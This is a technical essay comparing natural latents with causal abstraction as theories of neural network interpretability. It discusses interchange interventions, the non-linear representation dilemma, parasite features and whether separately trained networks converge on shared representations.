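A failed intervention can also mislead, because a network may use information even when removing it from one place has no effect. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies networks trained on nested brackets. A probe's estimate of the nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the corresponding direction from the main hidden state did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Interventions inside the attention mechanism, which moves information between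 positions, suggested that the first layer does use depth. F has no outgoing connections, so intervening on it never changes anything else, but in a trained network, a researcher usually knows only that the interventions tried so far had no effect.

### When the output is a function of the hidden state

In the adder with observables (x, y) and the output, z acts as noise, but many questions about neural networks concern a complete hidden state and the output it determines without noise. The natural latent is then the output itself. Redundancy holds because the hidden state determines the output and the output determines itself. Mediation holds too, because once the output is known, it is fixed whatever the hidden state is. Any other exact natural latent is a relabelling of the output.

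Suppose the adder's hidden state is (S, z). The natural latent between the hidden state and the output is then S + z, which has an entropy of 1.81 bits. S now fails both conditions. Its redundancy error is still 0.69 bits, and its mediation error is 1 bit because z still gives information about the output once S is known. The same argument applies to any two layers of a deterministic network if the earlier layer determines the later one. Their natural latent is the whole later layer, treated as a single variable.

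A natural latent can isolate an intermediate step if the observables leave out some of the variables. S is an exact natural latent between (x, y) and the hidden state (S, z), because both determine S and z tells us nothing more about x and y. But this depends on grouping x with y. If we group y with z instead, z is the most informative variable that both (y, z) and the hidden state determine. Given z, they still share half a bit of information because y partly predicts S, so no exact natural latent exists. A researcher who chose the first grouping would already have known, or guessed, that the network adds x and y first.

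Erik Jenner, who also co-wrote the survey of Wentworth's programme, raises this difficulty in *Research agenda*, a plan for a theory of abstractions of computations. In Wentworth's examples, noise wipes out low-level details over a distance, but a fully known deterministic computation has no such noise. Jenner grants that a deeper version of the idea might still apply. His own framework uses a commuting condition, with the steps of a program in place of interventions. He considers this much closer to causal abstraction than to Wentworth's mathematics.

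Computations can lose detail without noise, as the adder does when it merges x and y into S. But this loss depends on the rules of the computation, and a reversible computation loses nothing. For example, if a program replaces x with a bit that records whether x and z differ, an observer learns nothing about x from the new bit alone but can recover x exactly by also looking at z.

The gas has the same problem in principle. Wentworth and Lorell describe average energy as a natural latent between the states of a gas at different times, because chaos quickly wipes out all other information. But in classical mechanics, the exact state of an isolated gas at one time determines its exact state at every other time, so the natural latent between two exact states is the complete state, including every position and velocity. Average energy is the natural latent only for someone who measures with limited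 precision or sees only part of the gas. Real observers of a gas always have these limits, but a researcher with a copy of a neural network doesn't, because they can read every number in it.

Jenner also suggests that a network's inputs could supply some of the missing randomness. His example is a part of a network that detects trees, which is much less clearly meaningful if the inputs are only white noise. Similarly, the frequency of z in the adder changes how close S comes to being a natural latent.

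### One distribution or many

Mediation and redundancy constrain a single joint distribution of the observables and the latent, while causal abstraction constrains how two models behave under a set of interventions. The set can include doing nothing. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats ordinary observation as the result of such an empty intervention. Even with this case included, causal abstraction doesn't imply redundancy. For the undisturbed system, it requires only that the high-level model give the right probabilities for the summary. It doesn't require separate parts of the system to each determine that summary, and adding more interventions to the set doesn't introduce this requirement. For example, S in the original adder satisfies the causal condition for every intervention that has a translation, but it doesn't satisfy redundancy.

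Conversely, the two wirings of n₁ and n₂ have the same undisturbed distribution but respond differently to a swap. This is the usual situation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of causal question, about seeing, doing and imagining. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises its theorem that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data don't settle the answers at the higher levels.

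Geiger and colleagues study deterministic networks, so they leave probability out of their basic theory of causal abstraction and bring it back mainly to score approximate abstractions. Without a distribution over the inputs, the entropies in the redundancy condition for natural latents are undefined.

### Prediction, communication, control and explanation

To predict something in an undisturbed system, we need a summary of what we can see that keeps everything relevant to the prediction, whether or not the summary is a cause. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, give an example in which images may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar makes some behavior more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on the behavior, but a hidden factor produces the vertical bar and also makes the behavior more likely. Someone predicting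 the behavior should look for both bars, while someone trying to change it by editing the image needs only the horizontal one.

Chalupka and colleagues prove that this pattern is typical. Images can be grouped into predictive classes, whose members give the same prediction of the behavior, or into causal classes, whose members have the same effect on it. For almost all distributions, merging predictive classes produces the causal ones. Predicting the behavior well therefore usually requires at least as many distinctions between images as controlling it does, but the predictive classes don't show which distinctions can be dropped for control.

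Prediction doesn't always require redundancy, either. Someone who sees x and y needs only S to predict the adder's output as well as possible. Redundancy is useful when we don't know in advance which part of the system we will see, because any part gives us the same summary.

Redundancy is better suited to communication. Suppose Alice sees x and y, Bob sees only the output, and Alice wants to teach him a word for "S is 1". If the output is S + z, Bob's best guess about S is right only 75% of the time, so he often can't tell whether the word applies, but if the output is S + 3z, he always can. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents. Someone who sees n₁ and someone who sees n₂ could both use a word for F, even though F affects nothing.

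Control requires a causal condition. Someone who wants to raise the adder's output by 1 can do so by raising S by 1, whether or not an observer could later work out S. Setting F would not work in the first wiring but would in the second, and the two wirings can be distinguished only by the effects of interventions.

Geiger and colleagues want to know why a network made a particular prediction. Their standard is causal explanation, which identifies the parts of the mechanism that made a difference. Natural latents are better suited to describing what several parts have in common, but they don't explain how the parts came to share it. If n₂ copied n₁ instead of x, F would be exactly the same natural latent, but overwriting n₁ would now change n₂.

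Causal tests also have limits, because a test alone can show that a token affects a model's answer without showing what information the token carries. In one of Huang and Chang's examples, the original image had three objects, and the altered image had only one. Copying the remaining object's token from the original image's run into the altered image's run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3.

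## What the researcher must choose in advance

To apply natural latents, a researcher must first choose how to divide the world into observables. Causal abstraction requires choosing a high-level model, where in the network to look for its variables, and which class of alignment maps to search. These choices matter because a researcher with complete freedom can turn almost any variable into a natural latent and match almost any algorithm to almost any network that gives the right answers.

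### Dividing the world into observables

In their 2023 survey, Chan, Lang and Jenner object that Wentworth's definitions depend heavily on the choice of observables. For example, the bit x that the inert units n₁ and n₂ both store is an exact natural latent. But a researcher could change coordinates and describe the same units by their sum and difference, without losing any information. The sum is 0 or 2 and the difference is always 0, so the two numbers share no information, and the natural latent between them is a constant.

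Describing the same system with different variables can also create a natural latent. For example, three independent fair bits x, y and z share no information. Let p be 1 if their sum is odd and 0 otherwise, and let the observables be the pairs (p, x) and (p, y). Together, the pairs contain the same information as the original bits, because p, x and y determine z. Each pair determines p, and x and y are independent given p, so p is an exact natural latent. More generally, any variable in a system is a natural latent between itself and the system's complete state.

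Wentworth answers this kind of worry by saying that agents shouldn't treat the division as given. He and Lorell suggest looking for parts of the world that have natural latents. This isn't enough, because the pairs (p, x) and (p, y) have a natural latent too. They look wrong because both contain p, which nobody can work out without looking at all three bits. Requiring the observables to be separate parts of the world, such as distant regions of a gas, would rule out such pairs.

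The researcher also has some freedom in where to draw the boundaries. Suppose many small regions of a gas each determine its temperature and are independent given the temperature. The same is then true of any two groups of regions that don't overlap, so the left and right halves of the container have the same natural latent as the top and bottom halves. Similarly, with 2,000 flips of a coin, comparing the first thousand with the second gives the same results as comparing the odd-numbered flips with the even-numbered ones.

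Neural networks are harder to divide. The layers and the positions of words in the input provide some boundaries, but the units within a layer have no locations in space, and many units may jointly store a concept. Choosing whether to use two units as the variables, or their sum and difference, is then much like choosing an alignment map.

### An old problem about computation

Philosophers worried about the freedom to choose a map long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if running a program requires only a mapping from physical states to the program's states, then almost everything runs almost every program. For example, someone could label a rock's successive states with the steps of a chess program.

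David Chalmers replied that a real computer needs more than a matching series of states. Its parts must correspond to the parts of the program, and its parts must affect each other as the program's parts do. Geiger, Harding and Icard make this precise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A system runs an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after someone has used an invertible map to re-express the system in new variables.

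The rock fails this test if its states have no parts that interact like the variables of a chess program. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that if the researcher can use any invertible map, neural networks almost always pass the test, whatever the algorithm.

### Why any network can match any algorithm

The theorem needs five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
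- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that would clearly produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm in ordinary use.

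Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for a transformer, the usual design for language models, when its weights are random and it computes without rounding. The third assumption can fail in principle, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly all of their possible outputs.

The proof works because an interchange intervention usually creates a hidden state that no input produces. For example, a network that adds three bits might have a different hidden state, made up of two real numbers, for each of the eight inputs. The map first rewrites each state as a pair of labels (u, v), with a different u and a different v for each input. Either label identifies the input, so u alone determines the value of every variable that an algorithm could compute from the input.

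When the researcher swaps u between a base and a source, there are 64 possible combinations of labels. In eight of them the base and source are the same, and these are the ordinary hidden states. The other 56 never occur in ordinary runs, so the map can send them to any hidden states that are still unused. For each one, the researcher looks up the algorithm's prediction and picks a hidden state that makes the network give that output. Because the map now stores the algorithm's answers, the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%, whichever algorithm the researcher started with.

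The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. A free hidden state always remains, because countably many inputs produce at most countably many hidden states, while the space contains uncountably many points.

### Matches with untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore searched for maps of three kinds. The first leaves the units as they are, the second rotates them, and the third is a reversible neural network, which can also bend the space of hidden states.

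The first task came from Geiger and colleagues' 2023 experiments, in which a small network decides whether two pairs of objects are alike. When the maps were rotations, the score for an algorithm that first compares the objects in each pair fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. When they were reversible networks, the score was close to perfect in all three layers. So the original finding about where the network stores these comparisons depended on the restriction to rotations. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

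One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and does the rest of the work in one step, didn't fit, and every kind of map scored about 50% on it. Sutter and colleagues found no two hidden states alike among 1.28 million inputs, so a violation of the second assumption probably wasn't the reason. When they trained a reversible network on only 1,000 examples, it got over 99% of them right. With 1.28 million examples, it never exceeded 55%, even on its training data, so the map was probably too small for such a large lookup table.

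The second task uses language models. Given "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task, but reversible networks could match the algorithm to models of every size, and they scored 100% on models with random weights.

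The largest model started to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. Rotations scored high only once the model had learned the task, and came close to 100% only for the fully trained model. This looks like evidence that the model stores the variable linearly, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. They also point out that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. When that happens, the search has probably learned part of the task itself.

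Sutter and colleagues call the choice between flexible maps and rotations the non-linear representation dilemma. Flexible maps can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use, while rotations can miss variables that the network stores non-linearly. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a vector's direction to record a symbol's identity and the vector's length to record the symbol's position. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case, and to search only linear maps when they have a reason to expect linear storage.

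### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues introduce the problem with a thought experiment. A language model has a direction in its hidden state that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

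Now suppose a researcher proposes an absurd algorithm, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The researcher swaps the hidden state along a direction halfway between the new neuron and the number direction. For illustration, say that the number direction has the value −0.5 for every singular subject and that the verb becomes plural above zero. The swaps have these results:

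| Base | Source | Hidden state before (neuron, number) | Hidden state after | Verb after | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | The woman | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | Plural | Plural |
| The woman | The man | (1, −0.5) | (0, −1.5) | Singular | Singular |
| The man | The man | (−1, −0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | Singular | Singular |
| The woman | The woman | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | Singular | Plural |

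In the first row, the neuron's value differs by 2 between the base and the source. Because the direction lies halfway between the two axes, the swap spreads this difference over both and raises the number coordinate by 1. Gender now appears to control the verb, although nothing in the model connects them.

The last row shows the mistake, because a model that followed the rule would output "the woman are" without any intervention. An algorithm that gives the right answers in ordinary use would not produce such a row.

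Sutter and colleagues define the two directions that make up a parasite feature. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't. Along it, the hidden states of the first group all lie above a threshold δ_disc, and those of the second group all lie below −δ_disc. A steering direction controls the output. The network behaves one way whenever the state is above δ_steer along this direction, and the other way whenever it is below −δ_steer. An alignment map contains a parasite feature if it joins a discriminative direction and a steering direction that are causally independent in the network, and uses differences along the first to push the state along the second.

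With an invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the hidden state to

h = h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w

The map reads the difference between the source state and the base state along r and writes the result along w. A rotation forces r and w to be the same direction, so the example needs a compromise between the two axes. A general linear map can read along the discriminative direction and write along the steering direction at any strength.

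Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can do this whenever the two directions are distinct and

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc)

The gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary hidden state and the steering threshold, and max is the furthest any ordinary state lies along the steering direction. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs in the same group. The push must be strong enough to change the output when the base and source belong to different groups, but too weak to change it when they belong to the same group. Tight, well-separated groups make this easy. The proof also requires the network and the algorithm to agree in ordinary runs, because a swap within a group leaves the output unchanged.

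Rotations can find parasites too, but only if the two groups are already far apart compared with the distance the state has to move, because a rotation can't amplify the difference it reads.

### Agreement and addition

To test this on real models, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole hidden state and can then apply any invertible linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. The intervention swaps one of those two coordinates.

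For the false agreement rule, they trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. The main model was a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with no special neuron added. The extended maps made gender control the verb across many layers and had stronger effects than rotations. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, the best extended map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 on average, and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12. For comparison, an extended map trained on real number agreement in the Pythia model multiplied them by about 74.

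The addition experiment concerns an algorithm that researchers seriously propose, unlike the gender rule. To add 27 and 64, a person adds the last digits, gets 11, and carries a one. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry. If a network stores the carry as a variable, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answers over 99% of such problems correctly, but earlier work had failed to find the carry with rotations.

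The extended maps seemed to find it. But Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every version reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. A swap that changes the answer by 7 fits an algorithm that subtracts 7 from the sum whenever there is a carry and later adds it back:

x + y = (x + y − 7c) + 7c

where c is 1 if there is a carry and 0 otherwise. This algorithm always gives the right sum, so ordinary accuracy can't rule it out. Since hardly anyone would believe that Llama uses it, a similar score for the version with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses that one.

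Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found reduced Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that Llama hardly uses the subspace for addition, although other parts of the network may have compensated for its removal. Sutter and colleagues also plotted the outputs for different positions within the subspace. Problems with and without a carry separated along one direction, but the outputs changed along a perpendicular one. In subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the model's ordinary hidden states already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, since it might be stored nonlinearly.

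### Interpretability illusions

Parasite features extend an earlier dispute. In 2024, Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described what they called interpretability illusions. Their example also combines two directions. One separates the inputs but lies in the null space of the later layers, so it has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it doesn't distinguish between the inputs in ordinary runs, but changing it would affect the output. Swapping along a direction between them activates the dormant one, so the intervention produces the expected output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues argued that such a result doesn't describe how the network works.

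Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that using the null space isn't a fault in itself, because a network may store a variable along a direction that overlaps with the null space of later layers. A faithful intervention would then have to change the component in the null space too.

The adder with hidden units h₁ = S + z and h₂ = S − z fits their argument. Its output is h₁, so h₂ lies in the null space. A swap correctly replaces S only along the direction halfway between the two units. A rule against using the null space would forbid this swap, which gets all 64 pairs right, and leave only the swap of h₁, which gets half of them right. A critic could still reply that h₁ already contains the finished sum, so the network has no further use for S. The two sides disagree partly about what a faithful description should capture, and a higher score can't settle that part of the disagreement.

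Sutter and colleagues treat these illusions as a special case of parasite features. A parasite's discriminative direction can have a real use elsewhere in the network, and its steering direction can be active in ordinary runs. Gender, for example, helps a language model choose between "he" and "she". Sutter and colleagues argue that joining two causally unrelated directions is unfaithful, whether or not either one lies in the null space.

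### States the network never normally reaches

The dormant direction takes the network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and interventions commonly do this. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, compared hidden states before and after several kinds of intervention, including adding an average difference between two groups, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and using Boundless DAS. They measured how far the changed states would have to move to match the ordinary ones. Every method, including some that worked well by other measures, produced states that diverged from the ordinary distribution.

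Divergence can be harmless, as when a change lies in the null space and the researcher cares only about the output. It can also be harmless when it separates two variables that normally rise and fall together. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1) for one input and (5, 5) for another, and the next layer uses only the sign of the second number. Copying the second number from the first state into the second state gives (5, 1), which never occurs in ordinary runs, but the sign is still positive, so the network behaves as it should.

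The same swap becomes harmful if the network has another unit that computes max(0, a − b − 3) from the two numbers. This unit is 0 for both ordinary states but 1 for (5, 1). If the unit affects the output as the researcher predicted, the result will appear to confirm a hypothesis about a route that the network never uses. Grant and colleagues warn about such hidden pathways and about dormant changes in behavior, where a swap can give the expected output in the researcher's tests but still change what the network does in situations the tests don't cover.

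Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the search for an alignment map. The penalty grows as the states created by interventions move away from ordinary states along the directions the map uses for its causal variables. On synthetic tasks, the penalty made interventions work better on inputs unlike the training examples. They present it as a first step toward a solution.

It may offer only limited protection against parasite features. When a model handles plural subjects, its hidden states regularly fall in the region that produces plural verbs. A parasite feature can push the hidden state for a sentence about one woman into that region, and the result may look fairly ordinary compared with the model's other states.

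### Generalisation as the missing ingredient

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem about arbitrary maps rather than try to avoid it with a stricter definition. They argue that even a strange map shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms, one variable at a time. On a common view of causal explanation, this is most of what an explanation should provide. They are therefore inclined to say that abstraction under some invertible map is both necessary and sufficient for a network to run an algorithm.

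They also acknowledge the intuition that some networks don't really run the algorithms that match them. Their example is a circuit that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. It computes D₁, which records whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, computed from all four objects in a single step. We can define B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, so that B₂ records whether the second pair matches. Replacing D₂ with B₂ is invertible, and it turns the circuit into one that checks each pair separately and then compares the results, even though the original circuit never checks the second pair on its own.

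Geiger, Harding and Icard think the intuition comes from wanting to predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by checking each pair separately, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. We have no such reason to expect a circuit that goes straight to the answer to handle new cases. An algorithm is therefore more informative when its variables are stored in a form that the system itself uses, because new inputs are then more likely to be stored in the same variables. They cite work showing that variables located with linear maps help to predict how language models will handle altered versions of a task. They think this could justify preferring linear maps for neural networks, although a different restriction might suit brains.

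A result from Sutter and colleagues fits this view. Their maps for the task about Juana and Kristi scored low on names that hadn't appeared in training, as a lookup table would, because it has no entries for new names.

Testing on new inputs is a good check for memorisation but a weak one for parasite features. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences that describe something, such as a meal or a film, as good or bad. They trained a map to make the topic control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. The test sentences used none of the nouns or adjectives from training, but the swap still multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37. This isn't surprising, because the directions for topic and sentiment both apply to new words, and only the link between them is false.

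### Would a redundancy or mediation test catch a parasite?

The answer depends on the observables. Suppose that subjects are equally likely to be masculine or feminine and, independently, singular or plural, and that the network always makes the verb agree in number. If the two observables are the subject and the form of the verb, the subject's number is an exact natural latent. Its gender fails each condition by one bit, because the verb gives no information about gender and gender accounts for none of the information that the subject and verb share. The test detects the parasite, but reading the network's ordinary output would too.

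The carry is a more difficult case. Suppose one observable is the pair of numbers being added and the other is their sum. If the numbers are random and lie between 10 and 99, the carry has 0.99 bits of entropy, of which about 0.7 bits remain once the sum is known. Mediation fails by nearly 7 bits because the carry leaves most of the sum unexplained. But these figures follow from arithmetic alone, so they are the same whether or not a network actually carries. The test would therefore reject a genuine carry variable as well.

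Choosing other observables can lead to the opposite mistake. If two inert neurons both stored gender, then gender would be an exact natural latent between them, just as x is between n₁ and n₂, even though gender has no effect on the verb.

The redundancy condition might be more useful if applied to the two directions that the alignment map has joined. If a network already uses gender to set the number direction, the state along that direction should contain some information about gender in ordinary runs. In the thought experiment it contains none, so the condition fails by a full bit. The carry parasite would probably fail too, because problems with a carry differ from those without one along a direction perpendicular to the one that controls the answer. A variable that a network stores and uses along a single direction would pass.

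The parasite might still pass such a test if most of the women in a set of sentences happened to appear in groups, because gender and number would then be correlated. A genuine variable could also fail, because the network might not use it until a later layer. To help with this second problem, the researcher can swap the discriminative direction and leave the steering direction unchanged. If a later layer uses the variable, the output should change, but with the inert neuron it stays the same.

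## Which theory better explains shared concepts

A child can learn what "dog" means from a few examples, even though the word could have many meanings. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort 100 animals into dogs and non-dogs, and five examples, each labeled as a dog or not, can distinguish between at most 32 of them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that children narrow down the possible meanings almost completely before they hear the word. Adults who use the word must also have arrived at similar candidate meanings, or children would often settle on the wrong one.

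Quine gave reasons to expect much less agreement. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing doesn't settle which, because anyone who points at one also points at the other. In a 1975 paper he raised a similar worry about whole scientific theories: two theories might predict all the same possible observations and still be incompatible. So matching predictions don't explain why two people have the same concepts.

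The problem can be stated precisely for neural networks. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that turn each input x into a list of numbers f(x) and each possible output y into another list g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), as it is in GPT-2 and many other language models. By a known theorem, if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, and their lists vary in enough directions, then one network's f is the other's multiplied by a fixed matrix. Quine's worry therefore mostly doesn't apply to such networks.

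But two networks can make nearly the same predictions and still have different internal representations. Suppose a network's ten label vectors are arranged around a circle, and f(x) for each image points towards the vector for that image's label. A second network has the labels in a different order, so that cats are next to dogs in one network and next to trucks in the other. As the label vectors get longer, both networks become almost certain of the right label and the KL divergence between their predictions approaches zero, but the two arrangements stay as different as before. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some of these networks performed about equally well but had quite different internal representations.

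### What natural latents guarantee

The networks in this example still share something, because anyone who sees f(x) in either one can work out the label. If the observables are the image and its label, the label is very nearly a natural latent, and the translation theorem covers it, though not which labels are neighbours.

Even for a natural latent, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's. Bob could satisfy it by memorising every pixel of a photograph of a bicycle. The bicycle's colour would then be a function of what he remembers, but he wouldn't have a separate concept of colour. To explain shared concepts, the theory also needs the claim that learners tend to represent natural latents as separate variables. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect this, which they present as intuitions, not theorems.

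One reason is limited bandwidth. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything two observables share, so a system that has to predict one from the other through a narrow channel should tend to send the natural latent. In the three-bit adder with output S + z, someone who sees x and y and wants to predict the output needs to pass on only S, which takes 1.5 bits instead of 2. Someone who sees the output and wants to predict x and y has to pass on all of it, which takes 1.81 bits, because each of the four outputs implies different odds for x and y. These two people would learn different variables. If the output is S + 3z instead, S is an exact natural latent, and both people need to pass on only S. Limited bandwidth is therefore a reason to learn S in either adder, but people with different prediction tasks both have that reason only when S is a natural latent.

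The other reason is robustness. A natural latent is also the largest variable that each observable determines on its own, so a system that can't rely on any one input should tend to track it. For example, an animal that often sees only part of a predator needs a concept it can apply to whichever part is visible.

Neither argument shows that training will produce these variables. *Take 5*, a short essay on natural abstractions, points out that a network that has found one way to solve a problem gets no higher score for finding another, so it may never learn the concept that other systems use. In a related setting, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* proves that data from sufficiently diverse classes can determine the hidden concepts behind them, without assumptions about what type of concepts they are. Such results establish when the data determine one set of concepts, but they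 don't show that a learner will find it.

Chan, Lang and Jenner's survey, *Natural Abstractions*, separates the universality hypothesis, which is the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, from the claim that redundant information describes those abstractions well. The universality hypothesis could be true for reasons unrelated to natural latents, such as similar training data or similar brains.

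### Moving a variable from one network to another

In causal abstraction, two systems share a concept if the same high-level variable belongs to an accurate causal abstraction of each. Researchers can test this by taking the variable's value from one system and putting it into the other.

For example, suppose one network implements the adder with the hidden units S + z and S − z, and another stores S and z in separate units. If we run the first network on (0, 0, 1) but replace only its S with the value from the second network's run on (1, 1, 0), the first network outputs 3, which is correct for a sum of 2 and a last bit of 1. The networks share the variable S even though they store it differently.

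Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, developed a general version of this test. It learns a rotation for each network, and these rotations put the shared variable into matching coordinates. If h_i is the state of the receiving network and h_j the state of the source network, the new state is

h = Q_i⁻¹ [ (I − D_i) Q_i h_i + D_j Q_j h_j ]

Q_i and Q_j are the two rotations, up to a change of scale. D_i and D_j pick out the coordinates for the shared variable, and I is the identity matrix. Grant trains the rotations on swaps in both directions and on swaps within each network, then reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

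An older method, model stitching, learns a one-way map from one network's hidden state to another's and replaces the whole state. Stitching is an easier test to pass because the map only has to find one workable state for each behavior, and it can rely on information that the source network doesn't use. In one of Grant's comparisons, stitching worked almost perfectly with a two-dimensional map, whereas the two-way swaps needed about four dimensions.

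Grant's main experiments used small networks that receive between 1 and 20 items and then produce the same number of responses. Recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one step to the next, could exchange hidden states successfully when they differed only in their random starting weights. Exchanges between recurrent networks and transformers failed, even though their hidden states scored as fairly similar on two standard measures. They failed because, as earlier work found, these transformers recount the items at every step and so don't depend on a running count that another network could supply.

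Grant also trained recurrent networks on variations of the task. In one variation, the number of responses was the remainder after dividing the count by 4, and in another it was the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Swapping a single number variable worked well within each network. Swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so the networks represented numbers differently. The networks trained on remainders may have kept only the remainder, not the full count.

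Tests like these provide direct evidence that two networks use a variable in the same way, if the alignment maps are restricted enough to avoid false matches. They don't explain why the variable is there. A researcher needs two trained networks and a candidate variable to run them, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't imply that a third network will learn the same variable. A network has many accurate abstractions, and the definition doesn't favour the ones that other learners are likely to find. Natural latents let researchers make a prediction before looking inside a network. This makes them the better candidate for explaining why concepts are shared, but the explanation depends on the unproved step from translation to learning.

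### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that modern networks' internal representations largely agree.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions closest to that image's caption in a language model, and counted how many of the neighbours matched. The score is

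(1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models, and n is the number of items. More capable language models agreed more closely with vision models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways that size alone can raise such scores in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. When networks represent each input with many numbers and the sample is small, some measures show similarity even between unrelated representations. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high match by chance is more likely. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the whole calculation, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

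They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For CKA, a common measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them or the overall layout. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes their work to suggest that the original result may partly reflect spurious correlations. That concern is fair for measures like CKA, but chance correlations can't easily explain the trend in shared neighbours, because it survived the shuffling test.

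*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. The overlap generally grew with the models' capability, even after the correction for size. The trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to agree, and the same happened for local neighbours. Models therefore seem to agree on some large-scale structure when we compare which items are linked rather than how far apart they are.

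The agreement is also quite coarse. In the original test, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the items, and two models can agree on them because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items, or a little over one shared neighbour in ten, to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The overlap between images and text stayed stable only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, so that it always covered the closest 1%.

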